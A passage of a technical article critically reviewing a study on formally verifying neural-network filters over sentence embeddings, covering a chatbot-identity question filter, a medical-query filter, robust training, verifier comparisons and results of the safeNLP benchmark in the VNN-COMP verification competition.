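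ANTONIO also rotates the vectors, because a box must line up with the coordinate axes and fits badly around points that lie along a diagonal. For example, the smallest box around the points (0, 1), (1, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 4 by 4, with an area of 16. After a 45-degree rotation, the points fit into a box about 4.24 by 1.41, with an area of 6.

To find the rotation, ANTONIO puts the sentence vectors into a matrix X with one row per sentence. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives

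X = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the data extend along them. The product XV contains the same vectors measured along those directions. For the four points above, it gives exactly the rotation by 45 degrees.

How much the rotation helps is unclear. Casadio and colleagues rotated every box in their study, so there are no unrotated results for comparison. Principal component analysis also aligns the data with its main directions, which leaves less for the rotation to improve. Because the classifier takes rotated vectors as input, the same rotation must be used for every sentence, even if each sentence's rewordings spread out in a different direction.

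The next step is to draw the boxes. If the rows of a matrix X are now the vectors of one sentence and its rewordings, the box, or semantic subspace, is the set of all vectors x with

minᵢ Xᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ Xᵢⱼ for every coordinate j.

For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and its six word-level rewordings give seven vectors, enclosed in one box. Each of the 3,400 positive sentences gets its own box. Casadio and colleagues drew no boxes around the negative sentences, which have no common meaning and include everything else a user might type.

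They consider the convex hull of the points the ideal region, and say they use boxes because the hull takes too long to compute in many dimensions. But the hull would be a poor choice here even if it were easy to compute. Seven points in 30 dimensions lie in a flat slice of at most six dimensions, just as three points in a room lie in one plane. The vector of a new sentence would almost never fall in that slice. The box can contain new sentences because it is looser.

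After training, ANTONIO sends the network and each box to a verifier, which looks for a vector in the box that the network does not classify as a question about identity. If the verifier proves that no such vector exists, the box counts as verified. Ladner and colleagues describe how the same pipeline later produced a benchmark for the annual verification competition.

### The size of the verified part

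The verifier checks only the classifier, which has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs. Each hidden unit has a weight for every input and a constant, and so does each output for every hidden unit:

30 × 128 + 128 = 3,968
128 × 2 + 2 = 258

The total is 4,226 parameters. The encoder has about 22 million, roughly 5,200 times as many, and the proof covers none of them.

The resulting theorem applies to a sentence s only if E(s) lies in the box, and checking this requires running the encoder on s. If the developer replaces or retrains the encoder, the sentences' embeddings change and the old boxes no longer apply.

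This division was necessary in practice because, according to the 2023 paper, the best verifier of the time could handle at most a few hundred thousand nodes, far too few for a model like BERT. But most of the language understanding happens in the encoder. The classifier only has to separate vectors that the encoder has already arranged by meaning, and it classified 93.6% of the test sentences correctly without robust training.

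### Three measures

Casadio and colleagues use three figures to judge a set of regions S₁, …, Sₗ. The first is verifiability, the share of regions for which the proof succeeds:

verifiability = (number of regions proved) / l.

A high value is easy to get by making the regions tiny, so they add a measure of how much language the regions contain. Let V be the vectors of a set of reworded sentences. Then

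generalisability = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|,

which is the share of the rewordings that fall into at least one region.

The last measure concerns sentences that should not be there. Let W be the vectors of sentences from the other class. Then

embedding error = (number of regions that contain a vector from W) / l.

Suppose there are four boxes. The verifier proves three of them, so verifiability is 75%. Six of ten reworded questions fall into some box, so generalisability is 60%. One box also contains "do you like robots?", so embedding error is 25%.

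Verifiability depends on the network and the verifier. The other two measures, as defined, depend only on the encoder, the regions and the chosen sentences, so generalisability can be high even when the verifier has proved nothing about the regions.

### The trade-off

To measure generalisability, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 new rewordings of the positive sentences. They compared the word-level boxes with ε-cubes and with one large box around all positive sentences, which they shrank until it contained no negative sentence from the dataset. The table shows the results for an ordinarily trained network. ERAN is an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxation, and Marabou is a complete one that was developed from Reluplex. The widths are those of a cube with the same average volume.

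| Regions | Width | Rewordings inside | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 0.46 | 50.91% | 0% | not reported |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | 38.47% | 0% | 1.79% |
| Word-level boxes | 0.10 | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.95% | 88.67% | not reported |

The smallest cubes have excellent verification results, but all 3,400 of them together contain only 2,821 of the 144,500 rewordings, an average of less than one per cube. Most of the proofs probably cover only the sentence at the centre, like the certificates for toxic comments. Larger regions contain far more rewordings, but proofs for them mostly fail.

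Grouping the positive sentences into 50 to 250 clusters and drawing a box around each cluster did not help. ERAN verified at most 1.33% of those boxes.

The word-level boxes do better on both measures than cubes of nearly the same volume. The rewordings show in which directions a sentence's vector tends to move, so the box can be wide in those directions and narrow in others. Shape therefore matters as well as size, although size explains most of the difference between the smallest cubes and everything else.

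Casadio and colleagues find it encouraging that boxes filling about 6 × 10⁻²³ per cent of the space around the training data hold almost half of the rewordings. The boxes are wider than that percentage suggests, because in 30 dimensions halving every side divides the volume by about a billion. If the average word-level box and the whole space are each replaced by a cube of the same volume, the box is about a seventh as wide as the space.

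The 47.67% is also less impressive than it appears, because the rewordings come from the same original sentences as the boxes, and all the word-level changes come from the same rules. Short questions allow few changes of each kind. "Are you a robot?" has only four single-word deletions, for example, so the program must often have generated a sentence that had already helped to define a box. The test does not measure how many questions from new people would fall inside the boxes.

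### Training on the worst points in each box

Ordinary training gives the network no reason to treat a whole box alike. Casadio and colleagues therefore used projected gradient descent, a standard attack, to search each box for the point on which the network does worst. They then added the error at that point to the training loss. Each step of the search is

new x = proj[x + γ · sign(∇L)],

where L is the loss and ∇L shows how it changes with each coordinate. The sign determines whether to increase or decrease a coordinate, and γ sets the size of the step. If the result leaves the box, "proj" moves it back to the nearest point inside.

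The usual version works in a cube, so it takes equal steps in all coordinates. A box may be 0.2 wide in one direction and 0.02 in another, so a step of 0.05 would be reasonable in the first but overshoot the second. Casadio and colleagues let the step size γ differ between coordinates. Unlike training on interval bounds, this method penalises only the bad points it finds, so it gives no guarantee. A verifier still has to check every box afterwards.

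They compared it with data augmentation. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test sentences, then the share of regions of each kind that Marabou verified.

| Training | Accuracy | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Character-level boxes | Word-level boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.57% | 1.79% | 4.88% | 11.69% |
| Added character-level rewordings | 93.20% | 0.72% | 8.49% | 13.90% |
| Added word-level rewordings | 94.59% | 0.24% | 3.87% | 11.30% |
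| Worst points in cubes | 92.24% | 18.46% | 21.99% | 41.93% |
| Worst points in character-level boxes | 92.51% | 7.37% | 30.41% | 41.93% |
| Worst points in word-level boxes | 92.37% | 12.17% | 25.82% | 45.12% |

Training on the worst points in word-level boxes raised the share of those boxes that Marabou could verify from 11.69% to 45.12% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Adding rewordings to the data barely helped, presumably because a few extra examples don't change how the classifier treats the rest of the box.

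Casadio and colleagues conclude that training succeeded because the boxes contained information about language. The table only partly supports this. Training in cubes, which contain no such information, already raised the result for word-level boxes to 41.93%. Training in boxes instead added about three points to that result, and about eight to the result for character-level boxes.

The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of region. On the same network and word-level boxes, Marabou proved the property for 45.12% of the boxes and ERAN for only 10.75%. The property also holds on the boxes that account for this difference, but ERAN's bounds are too loose to prove it. Marabou is complete, so any box it fails to prove contains a vector that the network misclassifies, unless the program ran out of time.

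### Counting only what was proved

The word-level boxes contain 47.67% of the rewordings, but this figure includes boxes for which the proof failed, so it is not the share that the proofs cover. If the verified boxes held a proportional share of the rewordings, the proofs would cover about 5.6% before robust training and 21.5% afterwards. The true figures could differ because verified boxes may be smaller than average and boxes can overlap.

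A later experiment in the same study counted only verified boxes. Casadio and colleagues made up to 16 rewordings of each sentence: five with changed characters, six with changed words and five from Vicuna. They also tried filtering out rewordings whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. The measure was cosine similarity,

cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, and they kept only rewordings above 0.6. This removed a third of Vicuna's paraphrases of positive sentences. Marabou then gave these results:

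| Network | Boxes verified | Rewordings in verified boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robust training | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Robust training, filtered rewordings | 21.89% | 21.65% |

The proofs for the best network cover 21.65% of the rewordings (9,530 of 44,013). Fewer boxes passed than in the word-level experiment, probably because Vicuna's freer paraphrases made the boxes larger.

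The two columns are suspiciously similar. In the study's notation, the same set of rewordings is used to define the boxes and to measure generalisability. A box always contains the rewordings that defined it, so the share of rewordings in verified boxes would roughly equal the share of boxes verified. If so, the 21.65% mainly restates the verification result and contains almost no information about unseen sentences.

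Larger encoders did not increase the share of verified boxes. After robust training, the share was between 11% and 12% with two GPT-based encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters.

Robust training helped more in practice than the coverage of the proofs would suggest. The ordinary network recognised 91.3% of the positive test sentences but only 71.9% of their rewordings, while the best robustly trained network recognised 98.9% of the sentences and 94.1% of the rewordings. But it also raised more false alarms. On the test sentences, 85.1% of its positive verdicts were correct, compared with 95.7% for the ordinary network. Most of the rewordings it recognised lie outside any verified box, so the evidence that it handles them comes from ordinary testing.

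### "You a chump"

A verified box can also contain a sentence that does not belong there. Casadio and colleagues looked for such cases by rewording the negative sentences as well and checking whether any of the resulting 40,270 sentences fell into a verified box. For the best network, 101 did, all in three boxes, and the researchers report an embedding error of 3 in 3,400, or 0.09%.

The denominator is misleading because it includes boxes that Marabou did not verify. The counts seem to cover only verified boxes, since the study reports 27 and 72 misplaced rewordings for two networks tested on the same set of boxes, and these numbers would be equal if every box counted. Marabou verified 21.89% of the 3,400 boxes, or about 744, so the error rate among verified boxes is about 3 in 744, or 0.4%. That is still low, but more than four times the published figure.

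One of the misplaced sentences is "You a chump", a rewording of the negative example "Are you a chump?" Its vector lies in a box for a question about identity. Word deletion is a likely cause. If the program removes "robot" from "are you a robot", the remaining "are you a" is no longer a question about identity, but it still helps define the box. The box may then extend towards other questions that begin the same way.

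The proof for such a box is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the classifier will misclassify "You a chump". A better verifier would not help, because the specification itself requires the wrong answer.

Casadio and colleagues verified only boxes for the class that the disclosure filter should catch, so a mistake inside a verified box can only be a false alarm. A false alarm here does little harm. For example, a user who insults the chatbot is told that it is a chatbot. If a developer instead verified boxes of "harmless" messages, a dangerous message inside one of them would be certain to pass.

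Some apparent errors may also be faults in the data. The negative training examples include "are robot you you a", which looks like a scrambled version of the question.

A more serious problem is that the embedding error counts only sentences derived from negative examples, so it misses positive examples whose meaning changed when the program reworded them. Casadio and colleagues mention "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna turned into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new question is no longer about whether the chatbot is human, but the pipeline still treats it as a positive example. If it falls into a verified box, it therefore raises generalisability instead of the embedding error.

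Such changes are common. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's paraphrases from this dataset, and one judged that 20% no longer had the right label, while the other judged that 24% didn't. With about four paraphrases for each positive sentence, a typical box could contain nearly one sentence of the wrong class before filtering. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and the two people often disagreed about which labels were wrong, but it suggests that the true error rate could be far above 0.4%.

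The cosine filter may remove some of these paraphrases, but it relies on the same encoder, so it keeps any changed sentence that the encoder wrongly places close to the original. One original question is whether a computer's having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human". The reworded version has "it", meaning the computer, instead of "you". Both annotators rated the two sentences as close in meaning but agreed that the new one no longer had the right label, presumably because it is not about the chatbot.

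## Medical queries

The second filter that Casadio and colleagues studied should recognise health questions so that a chatbot can handle them with care. Abercrombie and Rieser (2022), in *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, give an example of what can happen without such a filter, in which a chatbot told a user that it was fine to mix Xanax, a sedative, with alcohol. The property to prove has the same form as for questions about identity. For every vector in a box around a medical question, the classifier must output "medical".

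### Titles from a medical forum

Abercrombie and Rieser took their medical examples from the titles of posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where health professionals answer questions from the public. They used titles because people write short messages to chatbots. After removing titles that were not questions, they had 1,417. They added 1,500 titles from random parts of Reddit as non-medical examples, for a total of 2,917.

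The only expert, an advanced nurse practitioner from Scotland's public health service, graded the medical queries as non-serious, serious or critical. "Any idea what these bumps might be?" is non-serious, and "Help with a mole" is serious. A question from someone who almost blacks out after getting up too quickly is critical.

Three crowd workers also labelled each query in part of the dataset. Abercrombie and Rieser measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement with the nurse on whether a query was medical was 0.74 for individual crowd workers and 0.86 for their combined labels. Agreement on how serious it was was only 0.42 and 0.58, respectively. The label for whether a query is medical therefore seems fairly reliable, but the risk levels depend heavily on one person's judgement.

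The non-medical half of the data is easy to classify, which affects nearly every result below. Gros and colleagues deliberately wrote negative examples that resembled questions about identity, but nobody looked for near misses here. A random Reddit title rarely resembles "Can I give my dog ibuprofen?" or "Which painkiller is the doctor in this series addicted to?"

Abercrombie and Rieser don't suggest that a system trained on these titles would do well in real use. The medical titles average 11 tokens, about twice the length of a typical message to a voice assistant or chatbot, and people may ask a chatbot more urgent first-aid questions than they would post on a forum.

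### One class for every level of risk

Abercrombie and Rieser use the risk levels that the World Economic Forum proposed for medical chatbots. The level depends on both the question and the answer. Recommending a next step is level I for a non-serious query, level II for a serious one and level III for a critical one. Offering a diagnosis or treatment is one level higher in each case. The developer of a general assistant could limit it to level I, while a specialist medical chatbot might go up to level II.

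Casadio and colleagues merged all three kinds of medical query into one class because serious and critical queries were scarce. The dataset paper doesn't include counts for these two kinds, but its classification results allow an estimate. Across five runs, the test sets contained 1,460 queries, of which 75 were serious and 15 critical. The whole dataset therefore probably has about 150 serious queries and 30 critical ones.

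A classifier can hardly learn the levels from so few examples. Abercrombie and Rieser trained BERT to grade the queries, and it never predicted "serious" or "critical". It labelled "Feeling I might faint at any moment, dizzyness, lightheadedness" as non-serious.

After the merger, the theorem guarantees only that that message and a question about harmless bumps both get the label "medical", and the chatbot then treats them alike. If its standard response is to decline to give advice, it will also decline when someone needs to be told to call an ambulance. Abercrombie and Rieser note that a developer may want the system to provide information in a critical situation, even though saying nothing is usually considered the safest response.

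The merger also makes it impossible to tell which questions the proofs cover. In the best result of the final experiment, the verifier proved the property for about 727 of 989 boxes and failed on the other 262. If the 989 questions have the same mix as the test sets, about 130 are serious or critical. All of these could be among the failures without changing the published percentage. There is no particular reason to expect this, but a developer would want to know whether it happened.

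Ordinary testing gave more reassuring results. BERT misclassified 36 of the 607 non-serious medical queries as non-medical, but only one of the 90 serious or critical ones. More serious queries may be easier to recognise as medical because they describe symptoms more plainly.

Casadio and colleagues suggest collecting a new dataset of only serious and critical queries and building verified filters around those. That seems like the right priority, but it would take many more examples than the 180 or so that exist.

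### Cubes and rephrasing boxes

The network has the same design as the one for questions about identity, and its inputs are again Sentence-BERT vectors reduced to 30 dimensions. It classified 94.49% of the test queries correctly after ordinary training. The regions surround the 989 medical questions in the training data.

Some of the earlier rewording rules did not suit these questions. Casadio and colleagues decided against adding negation because "pain when straightening knee" would become "no pain when straightening knee", which may or may not be a request for advice. Changing the tense often makes no sense either, since many of the titles have no verb. The researchers still used typing errors, and for freer changes they used Polyjuice, a language model that writes counterfactuals, which are variants of a sentence that need not keep its meaning.

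They generated 11,209 rewordings of the medical questions to measure how much language the regions contain. The table gives the results for the ordinarily trained network. As before, the width is that of a cube with the same average volume.

| Regions | Width | Rewordings inside | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 0.52 | 37.13% | 0% | not reported |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
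| Rephrasing boxes | 0.12 | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.09% | 97.86% | not reported |

The smallest cubes are an extreme example of proofs that cover almost no rewordings. ERAN proved the property for 97.86% of them, but all 989 cubes together contain only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings, and at least 979 cubes contain none. Reporting only the 97.86% would make the medical filter seem almost fully verified.

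The rephrasing boxes contain only 28 more rewordings than the cubes with ε = 0.05, so they capture language no better. They are slightly larger but much easier to verify, so shape again matters as well as size.

Robust training raised the verified share further. The next table shows accuracy on the test queries and then the share of regions that Marabou verified.

| Training | Accuracy | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Character-level boxes | Rephrasing boxes |
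|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49% | 37.96% | 64.03% | 61.57% |
| Added typing errors | 93.46% | 1.14% | 37.05% | 49.65% |
| Added rephrasings | 93.19% | 5.77% | 39.00% | 38.22% |
| Worst points in cubes | 95.04% | 62.57% | 79.32% | 66.22% |
| Worst points in character-level boxes | 95.09% | 51.70% | 77.59% | 76.58% |
| Worst points in rephrasing boxes | 93.49% | 57.45% | 81.94% | 82.24% |

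Training on the worst points in the rephrasing boxes gave the highest verifiability on those boxes, 82.24%, but lowered accuracy by one point. A developer might still prefer the network trained on character-level boxes, which is 1.6 points more accurate and has verifiability less than six points lower on the rephrasing boxes.

Adding rewordings to the training data lowered the verified share of rephrasing boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%, and also reduced accuracy. These networks fitted their training data more closely than the others, with 98% to 99% accuracy on it, so their boundary between the classes may have become more irregular.

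Knowledge of language seems to help more here than it did for questions about identity. In Marabou's results on the rephrasing boxes, the network trained in those boxes beat the one trained in cubes by 16 points. ERAN reverses the ranking, with 57.36% for the network trained in rephrasing boxes and 59.76% for the one trained in cubes. Marabou's ranking deserves more weight because ERAN's bounds are loose, but it could change if Marabou left some boxes unsettled.

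### Why two complete verifiers disagree

Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on the network trained in rephrasing boxes. CORA, which is new here, is incomplete like ERAN but also accepts zonotopes as input regions.

| Verifier | Region | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | boxes | 29.10% |

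Among the incomplete verifiers, ERAN proves the property about twice as often as CORA on the same boxes because it computes tighter bounds. CORA does much better with zonotopes, partly because they fit more tightly around the rewordings than boxes do, which leaves less to prove. The zonotopes may also contain fewer new sentences, but the study doesn't report how many. The 55.73% is therefore not directly comparable with the other figures.

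The gap of 6.17 points between α,β-CROWN and Marabou, about 61 boxes, is stranger. Both verifiers are complete, so they should agree on every box that both settle before timing out.

Time limits are the most likely cause. A complete verifier that runs out of time gives no answer, and the published percentage counts that box as not proved. α,β-CROWN can bound many subproblems at once on graphics processors, so it would finish more boxes within the same limit. Casadio and colleagues do not state their time limits or how many boxes ended without an answer, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Rounding errors or a comparison between separately trained copies of the network could also be the cause.

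Results from the annual verification competition fit the explanation. Casadio and colleagues turned their two filters into a public benchmark, *safeNLP*, in which every task has a time limit. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports a case in which two programs verified a box in about 10 and 18 seconds while the others gave no answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists similar cases.

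Casadio and colleagues say in one passage that Marabou achieves higher verifiability than α,β-CROWN, but their own comparison shows the opposite. This matters for the rest of the study because most of its figures come from Marabou. In the comparison, Marabou failed to prove about 176 boxes, and α,β-CROWN proved 61 more boxes than Marabou did. If those extra proofs are correct, the property holds on at least a third of the boxes Marabou failed to prove. Marabou's percentages elsewhere are then also lower limits on the share of boxes that contain no mistake.

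### The final experiment

In the last experiment, Casadio and colleagues replaced Polyjuice with Vicuna and built the boxes from the same mix of rewordings as for questions about identity. Marabou proved the property for 58.71% of the boxes after ordinary training and 70.61% after robust training. Applying the same cosine filter to the rewordings raised the figure to 73.47%. The corresponding best figure for questions about identity was 21.89%.

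The medical filter is easier to verify, probably because its two classes are much further apart than questions like "Are you a robot?" and "do you like robots?" Medical questions differ from random Reddit titles in their whole vocabulary, which leaves a wide space between the classes for the boxes to occupy.

Marabou again proved a smaller share of the boxes with larger encoders. After robust training, it proved 24.92% with s-gpt 2.7B, a GPT-based encoder with 2.7 billion parameters, and 20.19% with the 1.3-billion-parameter version. Casadio and colleagues point out that the boxes from these encoders have 10⁵² to 10⁵⁵ times the volume. In 30 dimensions, that makes them roughly 50 to 70 times as wide.

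However, volume alone is a poor explanation, because if an encoder's vectors are 50 times as long but otherwise the same, its boxes will be 50 times as wide and contain exactly the same sentences. The lower accuracy is better evidence of a real difference. After robust training, 14% of the queries that the s-gpt 2.7B classifier labelled medical were not medical, compared with less than 7% for the classifier using Sentence-BERT. The larger encoder's vectors may also lose more useful information when the software shortens them to 30 numbers.

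### What the 70.6% measures

Casadio and colleagues report that the best network's verified boxes contain 10,964 of the 15,530 medical rewordings (70.6%), and conclude that verification generalises well. However, the rewordings are almost certainly not new. If they were, this would be the most important result in the study.

Judging by their total, the rewordings counted in the test must be the ones the researchers used to build the boxes. Before filtering, the study lists 4,945 character-level rewordings, 5,934 word-level ones and 4,651 from Vicuna, for a total of 15,530. With five paraphrases for each question, Vicuna should have produced 4,945, so 294 are missing. A second round of generation would be very unlikely to fall short by exactly the same number.

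In that case, as with the identity questions, the share of rewordings in verified boxes should roughly equal the share of boxes proved. The next table compares the reported counts with the counts expected if the two shares were equal. For the filtered boxes, the calculation uses the 14,943 rewordings that passed the filter.

| Encoder and training | Boxes proved | Automatic count | Reported count |
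|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 58.71% | 9,118 | 9,135 |
| Sentence-BERT, robust | 70.61% | 10,966 | 10,879 |
| Sentence-BERT, robust and filtered | 73.47% | 10,979 | 10,964 |
| s-gpt 2.7B, ordinary | 13.44% | 2,087 | 2,489 |
| s-gpt 2.7B, robust | 24.92% | 3,870 | 3,957 |

For Sentence-BERT, the reported and expected counts differ by less than 1%. In the filtered case, dividing the reported count by 14,943 instead of 15,530 gives 73.37%, almost exactly the share of boxes proved. If the boxes had also contained many rewordings of other questions, the reported counts would be clearly higher. This seems to happen with the larger encoder after ordinary training, where the boxes contained about 400 more rewordings than expected.

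So the 70.6% measures the verifier's success a second time, and gives almost no information about whether a new medical question would fall into a verified box.

The earlier figure of 28.74% for the rephrasing boxes is a better guide because Casadio and colleagues generated a separate set of rewordings for that test. That figure includes all the boxes, proved or not. If the proved boxes contain a proportional share of the rewordings, the proofs for the best network in that experiment cover about 24% of them. Even that is probably too high for real questions, because the test rewordings again came from the same original questions as the boxes.

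High coverage is difficult because a new question is inside a box only if its vector lies within the permitted range in all 30 coordinates. If each coordinate independently had a 95% chance of being in range, only 21% of new questions would be inside the box.

A proper test needs questions that were not used to build the boxes. One way to get rewordings is to give volunteers a situation, such as having taken a painkiller before a party, and ask them to type what they would ask a chatbot. They should not see the original question, because people who rephrase a sentence tend to keep its structure. A second person should confirm that each response is a medical question. The researchers would then encode each question exactly as before and count it only if it falls into a box for which the proof succeeded.

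About 400 such questions, written by many different people, would be enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points. A separate set of recent questions from the forum would show how often the filter receives questions on topics that no box covers. Casadio and colleagues had already set aside medical questions for testing, but they report only how well the network classified them. Counting how many of those questions fall into verified boxes would also have been informative.

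### No embedding errors

Casadio and colleagues also reworded the non-medical training examples, which gave them 12,709 sentences. None of these fell into a verified medical box with any encoder or training method, so the embedding error was zero.

This is good evidence that the boxes don't spread into unrelated topics, but that is a weak requirement. The test sentences are variants of random Reddit titles. Only 1,137 are paraphrases by Vicuna, and the other 91% differ from the originals only in characters or words. The test contains few if any questions about pets' medicines, exam questions about the heart or remarks about hospital dramas, some of which might well fall inside a box.

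### Paraphrases that go wrong

The quality of the boxes depends on the rewordings used to build them. Two people checked 130 pairs of medical questions and rewordings, 50 of them written by Vicuna. They judged whether the meaning was the same, whether the grammar was acceptable and whether the label "medical" still applied.

One annotator said the label still applied to 88% of Vicuna's paraphrases, and the other said it applied to 74%. Most of the remaining answers were "unsure". The first annotator judged the label wrong for 4% of the paraphrases and the second for none. Both rates were far lower than for questions about identity.

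The paraphrases changed the meaning far more often than the label. The annotators gave 26% and 30% of Vicuna's medical paraphrases one of the two lowest of four ratings for similarity. A question can change a great deal and still be about health, so a broad class like "medical" tolerates bad paraphrases. Some examples are:

- "Where did my period go??" became "I seem to have misplaced my period."
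- "Hair loss!" became "Thou art bereft of thy tresses!"
- "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" became "Do you have a good chance of kicking the bucket while snoozing?"
- A question about headaches from not eating enough came back with low blood sugar as the stated cause, a diagnosis that the user never mentioned.

Casadio and colleagues also give "How many years will I be contagious?" as a variation on "How long will I be contagious?", apparently overlooking that "how many years" suggests a very different illness.

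These sentences would do more harm if the risk levels were still in use. An invented cause or a longer illness can turn a non-serious query into a serious one, and a box built from both versions would have no single correct level. Without the risk levels, the sentences mainly make the boxes larger than necessary and therefore harder to verify, as when a box has to include mock-Shakespearean English about hair loss.

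The cosine filter removed only 8% of Vicuna's medical paraphrases, although the annotators rated more than a quarter of those they checked as having low similarity.

The annotators did not agree well about labels. Their intraclass correlation over all 290 pairs from both datasets was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Casadio and colleagues call this below satisfactory. The measure may understate their agreement, because it treats the answers as numbers, with 1 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 3 for "unsure", so a disagreement between "yes" and "unsure" counts as larger than one between "yes" and "no". It also tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. Still, if two people can't agree on which rewordings keep the label, nobody can be sure that the specification is correct.

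### Missed questions and false alarms

The proofs cover only some questions, so a developer also needs to know how the classifier does on the rest. The usual measures are

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

where a true positive is a medical question that the classifier labels medical. Low recall means missed medical questions, and low precision means false alarms. A footnote by Casadio and colleagues swaps the two formulas, but their results appear to use the standard ones. Robust training should make the classifier answer "medical" more often, which raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the columns with those names change in exactly this way.

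| Training | Precision, test queries | Recall, test queries | Precision, reworded | Recall, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.23% | 93.25% | 95.20% | 89.64% |
| Robust | 93.35% | 97.36% | 92.38% | 95.17% |
| Robust, filtered | 93.13% | 97.17% | 92.51% | 94.93% |

Robust training without the filter cut the share of missed medical questions from 6.8% to 2.6%, and the share of missed reworded ones from 10.4% to 4.8%. This substantial practical gain doesn't depend on any proof. The filter made little difference here.

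The precision would be lower in real use because about half of the dataset is medical, while most messages to a general chatbot are not. If 5% of messages were medical and the error rates stayed the same, more than half of the alarms would be false.

In an experiment now of historical interest only, Casadio and colleagues also tried Vicuna itself as a filter, telling it to answer every medical query with a fixed sentence declining to give advice. Its precision was 58.95% and its recall 70.22%, and some answers gave the fixed sentence followed by the advice. The researchers excluded about 40% of the answers, which came back empty because of technical errors.

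The share of AI answers with a medical disclaimer fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*.

Verification researchers still use the medical network, but mainly to compare their programs. Ladner and colleagues report that *safeNLP* was still part of the competition in 2026. Nobody else appears to have published a formal proof about a medical text classifier.

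## A shared test for verification programs

Casadio and colleagues built a public benchmark, *safeNLP*, from their two filters. It has been part of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition since 2024. The competition's organisers run every entrant's program on machines of equal cost and publish the results, so outsiders can check how well verifiers handle these classifiers and how often the verifiers are wrong.

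### What one instance contains

An instance is a single problem for the verifier. In safeNLP it consists of

- a file with one of the two networks,
- a specification file, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each input and describes the forbidden output, and
- a time limit of 20 seconds.

The limits define a box around the vectors of one sentence and its rewordings. For a medical question, the forbidden output is any pair of scores in which the "medical" score isn't the higher one.

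The benchmark has 1,080 instances. At up to 20 seconds each, they take at most six hours, the competition's limit for one benchmark. A script draws them at random from all the boxes. If every box is equally likely to be drawn, about three quarters of the instances come from the dataset of questions about identity, which has 3,400 boxes, compared with 989 in the medical dataset.

### Three years of results

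The table's safeNLP results for 2024 come from *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), those for 2025 from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and those for 2026 from Ladner and colleagues. Each cell gives the number of instances proved, refuted by a counterexample, left unanswered, and answered wrongly. The third number includes timeouts, crashes and "unknown" results, which the published tables don't separate.

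| Program | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 421 / 659 / 0 / 0 | 433 / 647 / 0 / 0 | 418 / 662 / 0 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 418 / 662 / 0 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 277 / 586 / 217 / 0 | 331 / 647 / 102 / 0 | 387 / 660 / 33 / 0 |
| Bright | – | – | 278 / 659 / 143 / 0 |
| NNV | 166 / 165 / 749 / 0 | 172 / 176 / 732 / 0 | 254 / 645 / 181 / 0 |
| CORA | 266 / 269 / 545 / 0 | 338 / 644 / 97 / 1 | 258 / 639 / 183 / 0 |
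| SuperSimple | – | – | 161 / 662 / 257 / 0 |
| n2v | – | – | 161 / 644 / 275 / 0 |
| ACT | – | – | 139 / 585 / 356 / 0 |
| SobolBox | – | 795 / 215 / 49 / 21 | 0 / 203 / 877 / 0 |
| nnenum | 321 / 642 / 116 / 1 | 340 / 636 / 104 / 0 | 262 / 579 / 185 / 54 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 425 / 645 / 10 / 0 | 390 / 573 / 31 / 86 |
| NeVer2 | 161 / 466 / 453 / 0 | – | – |
| Marabou | 300 / 375 / 3 / 402 | – | – |
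| Agate | – | – | 162 / 0 / 257 / 661 |

α,β-CROWN has settled every safeNLP instance in all three years, and Vibecheck did the same in 2026. The benchmark can still separate the weaker programs, but it can't measure further progress by the best ones.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had an AI write Vibecheck over two months, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and mostly the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second in the main track of the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and gave no wrong answers on any benchmark.

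### Three boxes in five contain a mistake

In 2026, 662 of the 1,080 boxes (61%) contained a vector that the network misclassifies. The share was 61% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, and random draws easily explain such small differences. Better verifiers cannot lower the share, because the leading programs have already settled every box. The share depends on the classifiers, which had already undergone robust training.

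The published results don't separate the two networks. In Casadio and colleagues' own experiments, proofs failed far more often for questions about identity than for medical queries, so most of the counterexamples probably come from the identity filter. Many of these counterexamples may also be vectors that no message can produce.

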